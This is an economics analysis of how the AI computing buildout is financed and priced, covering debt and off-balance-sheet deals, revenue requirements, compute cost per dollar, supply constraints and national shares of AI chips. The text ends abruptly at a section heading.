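A country's investment equals what its people, companies and government save, plus what it borrows from abroad. An AI buildout of about $1.3 trillion a year therefore needs more saving, more foreign lending or money diverted from other investment. The US government is already borrowing about $2 trillion a year (Brown 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*), and home buyers and other companies are competing for the same funds.

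So far, the AI buildout seems to have displaced other investment. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that US data-center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT launched, and technology investment as a whole grew by 50%. Yet total private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because many kinds of investment outside technology, software and research fell relative to GDP. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the buildout is making workers and electricity more expensive and reducing home construction.

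The IMF (2026) describes a two-speed US economy, in which construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates are falling behind. It is hard to say how much of this was caused by AI, because high interest rates might have held those industries back even without an AI boom.

The New York Fed (2026) notes that until late 2025 the major AI companies paid for nearly all their capital investment out of retained earnings, so credit market conditions hardly affected them. Their investment is now too large to fund this way. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital expenditure in 2026 to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest cloud companies need about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, and that more than half of it will come from outside the companies.

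His main example of the new financing is Hyperion, a Meta data center of about two gigawatts that costs around $30 billion. That is close to his estimate for buildings and power alone, so the chips would presumably cost extra. Meta sold 80% of the equity to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the project's value, at an interest rate of 6.58%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name at a rate at least one percentage point lower, saving more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

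Meta pays extra to keep the debt off its balance sheet. It will rent the site on four-year leases for up to 20 years from 2029, and can leave at the end of each lease. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference. Current accounting rules let it report neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability, although it is certain to owe one or the other. The credit-rating agency Moody's counts about $970 billion of lease commitments at the largest cloud companies, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

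Arrangements like this let companies spend more, which raises the compute share for a while. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they also make a sudden fall more likely. Lenders rely on a few tenants that all depend on demand for AI. The equipment can stop being useful before the debt is repaid. If a site is connected to the grid late, rent is delayed while interest is still due. Borrowing typically funds 70% to 80% of a data-center building, so a moderate fall in its value can wipe out the owners' stake.

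Companies in the AI supply chain also finance one another. According to Bank for International Settlements research cited by Yicai, 55% of the investment that US companies in the chain received between 2021 and 2025 came from other companies in the chain. A fall in one company's sales could therefore reduce the income and funding of several others.

Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't think a crisis is imminent. High demand and better models could produce enough income to support everything he expects companies to build. But for investors to earn 10% a year, the infrastructure has to bring in about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032, or roughly 9% of GDP. Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, compares this with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion a year at the time. Revenue would have to grow from that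 level by roughly 80% a year to reach $3.7 trillion by 2032.

Faster economic growth would help only a little. In 2032, $3.7 trillion will be 9.8% of GDP if nominal growth averages 3%, and 8.5% if it averages 5%. Customers would need a very good reason to spend that much. The most likely reason is the one Epoch AI gives, that AI does work they now pay people to do. About 15% of what US employers pay their workers would equal 9% of GDP.

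Some of the early growth has been much faster than 80%. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, though the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. But Gartner, a research firm, expects US AI data centers to receive less than $3.6 trillion in total revenue by 2030. It calculates that they need $8.5 trillion by then to earn a 12% return on capital.

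### Cautious investors and longer waits

Investors became more careful in October 2026. Yicai reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. The yield on some bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, briefly reached about 16%. At the end of the month, the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative and predicted that in 2027 Meta would spend $71 billion more than its operations brought in.

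Money was still available, though. In the same month, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease. AI companies issued about 10% of US investment-grade corporate bonds in the first half of 2026, up from about 2% in 2023. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September that companies were so eager to build that higher interest rates wouldn't deter them much. He expects the boom to end in oversupply and falling prices, as property booms usually do.

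Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that spending on compute would slow down without a crash. No investor knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will probably pay for roughly a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one. The larger the increase, the longer they have to wait for it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. Epoch AI thinks that at around $300 billion, chip makers would need to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

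Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds, on average, about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

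The size of that delay is debatable. One extra year for each tenfold increase would delay a 67-fold increase by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the waits accumulate from one stage to the next, but it accepts that the extra wait per stage could be as short as four months. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Investors also might not wait for results if they could predict them from tests of the models. The big companies' spending plans for 2026 show no slowdown yet. The argument is still useful because it gives a reason the share's rise could slow even if lenders remained willing.

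### What slower growth in compute would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect what AI systems can do. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

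In their model the time horizon, H, depends on training compute, T, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. If 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then in logarithmic growth rates

g(H) = γ × [g(T) + g(A)]

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. The model has

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used in experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can be steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E). If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's total research compute, R, then

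g(H) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Slower growth in compute reduces progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those numbers, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as research compute.

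One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down. Under this forecast, AI systems would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the past trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

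If the compute share stopped rising and growth in research compute slowed to 35% a year, as growth in total US capacity would, the effect would be larger. Under the same equation, the time horizon would double about every two and a half years, compared with every seven months before. A developer could delay this by moving compute from customers to research. Epoch AI similarly thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger part of their compute.

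The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing larger and smaller models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but it leveled off a little among the largest models. If that leveling is real, AI systems would reach week-long tasks seven years late rather than two.

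Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, rather than researchers' labor, limits the improvement of algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If research staff kept growing at the recent pace, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the assumption rules out AI systems that quickly improve algorithms on their own without more compute. If such systems existed, capabilities might keep improving rapidly even after the compute share stopped rising.

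## How much computation a dollar buys

In March 2026 a customer who signed a one-year contract could rent an Nvidia H100 for about $2.35 an hour. The chip can do roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, so a dollar bought at most about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Five months earlier the rent for the same chip was $1.70 an hour, so a dollar bought up to 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

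The rent for computing power has to cover the building, the electricity and the computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a new data center. Much of the equipment money goes to Nvidia, which spends about a quarter of its revenue on making its products and keeps the rest as gross profit. When customers spend more on compute, they may get more chips, or the companies that supply it may charge more for the same number.

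### The long fall in the cost of computing

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of a calculation from 1850 to 2006. He measured speed relative to a person working by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several: addition times for the early machines, formulas combining speed and memory for mid-century computers, and standard sets of test programs for recent ones.

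Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, with nearly all of the fall coming after the Second World War. A calculation on a typical machine of the 1940s was only about 18 times cheaper than one done by a clerk.

Nordhaus also measured the cost of computation in hours of work. An hour's pay bought about 73 trillion times as much computation in 2006 as in 1850. Real wages rose about tenfold over that period, so this gain was about ten times the gain from cheaper computing alone. On a logarithmic scale, rising wages accounted for about 7% of the increase.

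*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the record to 2022. It measured CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers, by their scores on standard test programs. It measured GPUs, the chips that run most AI, by FLOP per second at 32-bit precision, which stores numbers to about seven decimal places. The results are reported as base-10 logarithms, so a decline of "8%" a year for GPUs means that a dollar bought about 21% more computing each year.

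The newest trend comes from Epoch AI, which divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

| What one unit of computing is | Period | Yearly gain in computing per dollar, after inflation |
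|---|---|---|
| Calculations relative to a person working by hand (Nordhaus) | 1850–2006 | 21% |
| CPU scores on test programs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 57% |
| | 2005–2015 | 23% |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| 32-bit operations on GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 39% |
| | 2015–2022 | 21% |
| Peak bit-operations on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% |

These rates depend considerably on the unit of computation. The 3% for CPUs is an average of four tests with different results. Between 2015 and 2022, computing per dollar rose by 10% to 13% a year on the two tests of how much work a machine completes in a given time, but fell by 13% a year on a test of how quickly it finishes one task with decimal numbers. The first two tests are a better guide to AI work, which splits easily into parts that run at the same time.

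*GPU computational performance per dollar* (Our World in Data, 2025) notes that newer GPUs often support number formats that are faster and less precise than 32-bit. A 32-bit measure misses those gains. Epoch AI's unit includes the faster formats but doesn't count lower precision as a gain in itself, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same on both. A developer whose model works just as well with 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations per dollar from that chip, so the 49% may be too low for that developer.

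The 49% is also an average of a slow period and a fast one. Price-performance rose by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66% for the average. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is about 40% a year.

The trend of 49% a year is faster than the 29% in Korinek and McKelvey's rental figures, partly because a quarter's sales are all new chips while the installed stock includes old ones. At 49% a year, the computing that a dollar buys doubles in 1.7 years, while nominal GDP growing by 5% a year takes about 14 years.

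(Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily mean smaller bills. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running standard tests on new AI models costs as much as before or more, because the models are larger and do more reasoning.)

Epoch AI gives each chip one price for as long as it is on sale, except the H100, whose price it lowers slightly each year. So, like Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, Epoch AI's trend can't show how a shortage affects prices.

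### When more spending raises the price

One buyer can usually rent a few thousand extra chips without affecting the price. All buyers together can't, because the extra chips have to come from somewhere. How much the quantity responds depends on the elasticity of supply, written ε: a 1% rise in price leads suppliers to provide about ε% more. In symbols,

Q = a × p^ε

where Q is the quantity of compute, p is its price, and a stands for technology and the number of factories. Total spending is M = p × Q. Replacing p with M/Q and solving for Q gives

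Q = a^(1/(1+ε)) × M^(ε/(1+ε))

So quantity varies as spending to the power ε/(1+ε).

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Extra compute if spending doubles | Rise in price if spending doubles | Extra compute if spending rises 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | None |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% | 2.4% |

The last column applies to an economy that grows by 3% in real terms and spends a constant share of GDP on compute. At a fixed price-performance, it would get 3% more compute, but unless supply is very elastic, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices.

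The formula treats *a* as constant, so it describes what extra spending does at a given time. But *a* rises from year to year as engineers design better chips and companies open factories, so price-performance can improve quickly while spending soars, even if it would have improved faster with less competition for chips.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The supply of H100s is close to fixed. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory, fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Higher rents could no longer cause many more of these chips to be made.

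SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 companies in the rental market, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the rent on one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Computing per dollar on an H100 therefore fell by 28%, enough to cancel about ten months of progress at the 49% trend. Rents rose because demand for AI agents and for generated images and video grew faster than the supply of new chips. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop sharply as Blackwell chips arrived.

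List prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for reserving an H100 rose 15% between August and October 2026, and that Runpod, a smaller cloud company, raised its price by 21%.

The average buyer paid less than these increases suggest. For most of 2026, large AI developers and cloud companies took nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years. Few chips were left to rent on shorter terms, so a few desperate customers could push up the price of those. Developers that had signed long contracts before the shortage didn't pay the new rents on the chips they had already contracted for.

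Memory was also scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some data-center operators postponed or abandoned projects in response, which reduced the supply of compute and raised rents further.

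Nvidia's accounts, however, show that it did not use the boom to raise its prices much relative to its costs. Its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.6% on revenue of $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 and 73.4% on revenue of $57.0 billion a year later (NVIDIA, 2025). In the quarter to October 2026, it reported a margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion. Revenue had more than tripled in two years, while the margin had hardly changed.

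Production costs may have risen, though, since they include what Nvidia pays its suppliers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a margin of only 71% to 72% in the following quarter. Nvidia would then spend 28 or 29 cents of each dollar of revenue on production, up from 25. Expensive memory may be part of the reason.

With a steady margin of 75%, Nvidia's customers still pay about four times what its products cost to make. If competition pushed the margin down to 50% and costs stayed the same, Nvidia's prices would halve, and a dollar would buy twice as much computation. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip already offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners and leaves out any profit Google makes by renting the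 chip to others.

Factories and power connections limit how quickly the supply of computing power can grow. In March, SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was short of capacity for advanced chips, and that prices were rising for gas turbines and data center space. Nvidia is reserving supplies further ahead, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026. Building a gigawatt data center takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

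A data center needs all its inputs at once, so the scarcest one determines how much compute gets built. If grid-connected sites are the scarcest input, doubling the budget for chips mainly raises the rent of those sites. Developers can then add computing power only by installing chips that do more computation per watt.

SemiAnalysis found that contract rental prices for Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November 2026, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the firm attributes the fall to new supply and sees no weakening of demand. An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 290,000 GB300s, and most of it will be available on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, some of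 it for short-term rental. Another 300 megawatts became available when new US export rules affected foreign customers.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that there are now two markets. He said that rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising steeply, and that the falls were mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. Musk is not a neutral observer, since SpaceX both rents out chips and was looking for more to rent. But SpaceX's own prices fit his account. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that the company cut rents on small Blackwell clusters by up to 35%.

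The prices don't determine a single value for ε, because demand and technology were changing at the same time. They suggest that supply hardly responds within a few months but responds much more within a year or two. A sudden rise in spending therefore buys little extra compute at first, while a rise that suppliers see coming buys more. Suppliers can mostly see economic growth coming, because it is slow and fairly predictable, and a rise in spending of two or three percent a year is unlikely to cause a shortage by itself.

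### Economic growth and chip research

Growth can also increase how much computation a dollar buys, because a larger economy can pay for more research into chips. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has held for decades only because companies kept adding researchers.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb divided semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. They found that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort grew by 6.8% a year while the number of transistors per chip grew at a steady 35%, both in logarithmic terms. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate of transistors per chip halved about every ten years.

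A version of Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms describes this:

dA/dt ∝ R × A^(1−β)

A is now the number of transistors per chip, R is research effort, and β again measures how much harder progress becomes. A grows at a steady rate when R grows β times as fast as A, so the measured growth rates imply a β of 6.8/35, or about 0.19.

Slower growth in research would slow progress only gradually. If research effort grew by 3% a year from now on, growth in transistors per chip would fall from 35% to 26% after ten years and 22% after twenty, and would eventually settle at about 15%. Even if research effort stopped growing, the rate would be 21% after ten years. Existing researchers would keep making progress, but each improvement would take them longer.

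If the economy and research effort both grew one percentage point faster each year, the equation suggests that chips would have about 15% more transistors than otherwise after ten years and about 60% more after twenty. The economy would be only 11% larger after ten years and 22% after twenty. Over a long enough period, faster growth could increase computing power more through research than through the money available to buy chips.

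But this assumes that a richer economy can hire more researchers. When output per worker rises, researchers' wages generally rise too, so a fixed share of GDP pays for about as many researchers as before. Research effort then grows only as fast as the workforce, which is less than 1% a year in the United States. The 18-fold increase must have come largely from companies spending a rising share of income on chip research, much as the recent boom came from a rising compute share.

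AI spending is currently paying for a large increase in research. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, rose by 57% in the year to October 2026 and by 36% the year before. Those increases depend on growing sales. If the compute share stopped rising, chip companies' revenue would grow more slowly. Their research would probably grow more slowly too, which would eventually slow the improvement in price-performance.

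Higher transistor counts account for only part of that improvement. Chip designers have also gained a great deal from simpler number formats and circuits specialized for AI, so the 35% and the 49% measure different things. Bloom and colleagues' finding is a reason to doubt that any such rate will continue without growing research budgets, but forecasters can't use it to predict how fast AI chips will improve over the next few years.

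### Bought, installed and used

The figure of 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar assumes that the chip runs at peak speed for the whole hour. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it got 38% to 43% of peak speed from up to 16,000 H100s while training its largest model. At 40%, a dollar of rent in March 2026 bought about 6 × 10^17 useful FLOP. Adjusted for inflation, that is nearly twice the 4 × 10^17 that Cotra assumed for 2025.

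Some chips sit idle. Epoch AI counts chips when manufacturers sell them, but it may then take months before a chip has a building or a power connection. Other chips are ready to use but have no customer, or their customer has no work for them.

In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that cloud providers had sold out and that customers were fully using its installed chips, including older generations, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. "Fully using" means the chips were busy, but they could still have been running at 40% of peak. Nvidia also has an interest in describing demand as strong.

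A year later, there were signs of unused capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers suggest that some startups had committed to more capacity than they could use. Anthropic reportedly planned to let its lease on about 50,000 H200s expire. Those chips represent less than 0.5% of US AI capacity in 2025, and Anthropic may prefer newer ones. None of these reports gives the percentage of chips that are idle, so they can't establish how far use has fallen behind installation.

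Idle time can greatly raise the cost of computing. Nordhaus assumed that people used each computer for 2,000 hours a year, or 23% of the time. A chip that runs day and night does more than four times as much work for the same purchase price. But this gain can happen only once, and AI data centers already have most of it. Better software might also raise speed above the 40% of peak, but by a factor of 2.5 at most.

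Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If computing per dollar rises by 49% a year, a new chip offers about seven times as much performance for its price as one bought five years earlier. The old chip still works, but at some point the electricity and space it uses are worth more to a newer one. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median listed rent for GPUs released before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. For GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. (The set of chips on offer changes from month to month, so these medians are only a rough guide.)

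Shortages delay this kind of obsolescence. SemiAnalysis reported in March that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rent they had agreed to two or three years before. Six months before that report, financial analysts had criticized cloud companies for assuming that their chips would stay useful for six years.

How long chips last hardly affects total capacity while sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, chips more than four years old account for less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold. If spending grew only as fast as GDP and computing power sold grew by 35% a year, that share would eventually reach about 30%. Companies would then have to spend much more of their budgets on replacing old chips to maintain their capacity.

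## Whether computing capacity has followed GDP over time and across countries

Computing capacity has not been proportional to GDP over time or across countries, which suggests that the size of the economy does not largely determine it. World computing capacity has grown at least ten times as fast as world output since the 1980s. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP but almost three-quarters of the computing power of AI chips.

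### Computing and world output since 1986

Hilbert and López (2012) provide the longest worldwide record of computing capacity in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*. Using about 300 sources, they inventoried computing devices from pocket calculators to supercomputers and added up their speeds in instructions per second. The totals measure how much the machines could compute, which is more than people actually used them for.

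| Year | World computing capacity (instructions per second) | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 95% |

Real world output grew by around 3% a year in all three periods, so economic growth can't explain why computing sped up.

Part of the reason is a shift from general-purpose computers, such as laptops and phones, to chips that do one job inside another device, such as the controller in a microwave oven or the graphics processor that draws a computer's display. In Hilbert and López's data, general-purpose computers had 41% of the capacity in 1986 and 3% in 2007, by which time graphics processors had most of it. Counting only general-purpose computers would make the 2007 total about one-thirtieth as large.

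General-purpose computing capacity grew by 61% a year and specialized capacity by 86%, both far faster than world GDP, which grew by 6%. The GDP figure must include inflation, since it is about twice the real growth rate. In logarithmic terms, GDP growth was about 12% of the growth in general-purpose capacity and 9% of the growth in specialized capacity.

Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research institute, reports that the world's AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. World GDP in current dollars grew by around 5% a year over the same period, or about 4% as fast on a log scale. The capacity figures don't continue Hilbert and López's series, because they leave out ordinary computers and use a different unit. They are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about 1.5 times in either direction.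 Even if the latest total were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, capacity would still have grown between 2.9-fold and 3.8-fold a year.

The growth rate of AI computing capacity has also changed without a matching change in economic growth. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100. Global real GDP growth stayed close to 3% a year throughout.

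### National shares

GDP is a poor guide to how many AI chips a country uses, though it may be a reasonable one for the chips in cars and washing machines. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) assumes that countries use chips in proportion to their GDP, and so estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips.

The newest figures come from a database of AI chip imports that Epoch AI released in October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI adds the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

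| | Share of world GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | Share of world GDP adjusted for purchasing power, 2025 | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 15% | 72% |
| China | 17% | 20% | About 10% |
| European Union | 18% | 14% | About 4% |
| India | 3.5% | 8% | Some of the remaining 14% |
| Gulf states | 2% | 2% | Some of the remaining 14% |

The GDP shares are approximate, and the Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. The EU's 4% is a rough calculation from older data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 17 times as many H100-equivalents in the United States (850,000) as in the EU (50,000) in March 2025, and dividing the US share of 72% by 17 gives about 4%. That dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the EU's true share could easily be half or double this estimate.

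The 14% that includes India and the Gulf also covers Japan, South Korea, Britain, Malaysia and all the remaining countries. Some published rankings put the Gulf far higher. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, and no such chip exists. The site's US figure of 39.6 million is also nearly twice the 20.2 million that Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives for the whole world in March 2026. The ranking probably includes unbuilt data centers.

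The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that the United States accounted for 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026.

### Companies, capital and energy

The EU has less than half as much AI computing as China, although its economy is slightly larger at market exchange rates. Export controls are the usual explanation for China's small share, but they can't explain the EU's, because the EU faces no comparable restrictions on buying Nvidia chips.

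The EU lacks a company like Amazon or Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies already had large cloud businesses, hundreds of millions of customers and enough profit to pay for the early part of the boom themselves. Worldwide spending on data centers will be almost $1 trillion in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the biggest American technology companies account for about two-thirds of it.

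Some of that money comes from European customers and investors, so European output helps pay for chips that count toward the American share.

Companies also build where they can get power and permission quickly. The Carnegie Endowment finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries, though limited grid capacity, permit rules and local opposition are starting to slow them.

The Gulf states are trying to use cheap energy and state money to make up for having few large technology companies. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes large projects by state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A government that puts oil income into data centers can raise its compute share much faster than its GDP. But the 2026 war in Iran made such plans riskier, and Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in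 the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Export controls and what money can buy

The US government restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so even well-funded Chinese companies get less computing power for the same money than they would elsewhere. In the identity C = Y × s × e, the controls lower e for Chinese buyers.

Judging by import data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chip models. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere (10/18 divided by 90/82 is 0.51).

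Chinese manufacturers can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much computing power in total.

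Because the supply of chips China can buy is nearly fixed, a few percent more GDP would add very little to its computing power, but a change in US export rules could add a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips into China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the sale would more than double its stock.

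Smugglers have still brought some chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of that two million, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One sign of the smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The Chinese government also limits purchases, because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips have almost a third as much computing power as China had in total at the end of 2025, and economic growth would not bring them into mainland China without that approval.

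### Exchange rates and purchasing power

The table has two columns for GDP because a dollar buys more in India than in the United States. To compare living standards, economists adjust GDP for purchasing power by valuing each country's output at a common set of prices, so that a haircut in Mumbai counts for about as much as one in Boston. This adjustment roughly quadruples India's GDP and doubles China's, which makes China's economy larger than America's.

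GDP adjusted for local prices is a misleading measure of how many chips a country can buy. Nvidia sells its chips at world prices, usually in dollars, and an Indian company has to buy those dollars at the market exchange rate, so low Indian prices for services such as haircuts don't make the chips cheaper.

India's GDP in 2025 was about $4 trillion at market exchange rates and about $17 trillion adjusted for purchasing power. Suppose India had spent 0.71% of GDP on AI computing, as the United States did, at the same average cost of about $20,500 a year for each H100-equivalent.

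- At market exchange rates, India would have spent about $28 billion and had the use of 1.4 million H100-equivalents.
- With the adjusted figure, it would appear to have $121 billion to spend, enough for 5.9 million.

The second answer is more than four times too high.

Local prices affect part of the cost. About a third of the cost of a new US data center is for the building and power infrastructure, and Indian builders earn much less than American ones. If that whole third cost 4.25 times less in India, in line with the general difference in prices, a data center would cost about 24% less than in the United States. The $28 billion would then pay for about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. This overstates the saving, because transformers, cooling equipment and gas turbines also sell at world prices.

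(The adjustment is less misleading for chips that a country makes itself. Huawei pays its engineers in yuan, so China's domestic chip industry can do more with its budget than the exchange rate suggests.)

Growth in a country's ability to buy imported chips depends on growth in its dollar GDP, which is roughly real growth plus domestic inflation minus any fall in the currency. From 2022 to 2025 China's real GDP grew by about 5% a year, around twice as fast as America's. But prices in China were flat or falling and the yuan weakened, so its dollar GDP grew by only about 2% a year, compared with about 6% for the United States. A forecaster who used real growth would have expected China to gain on the United States in its ability to buy chips, when it was falling behind.

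### Location, ownership and use

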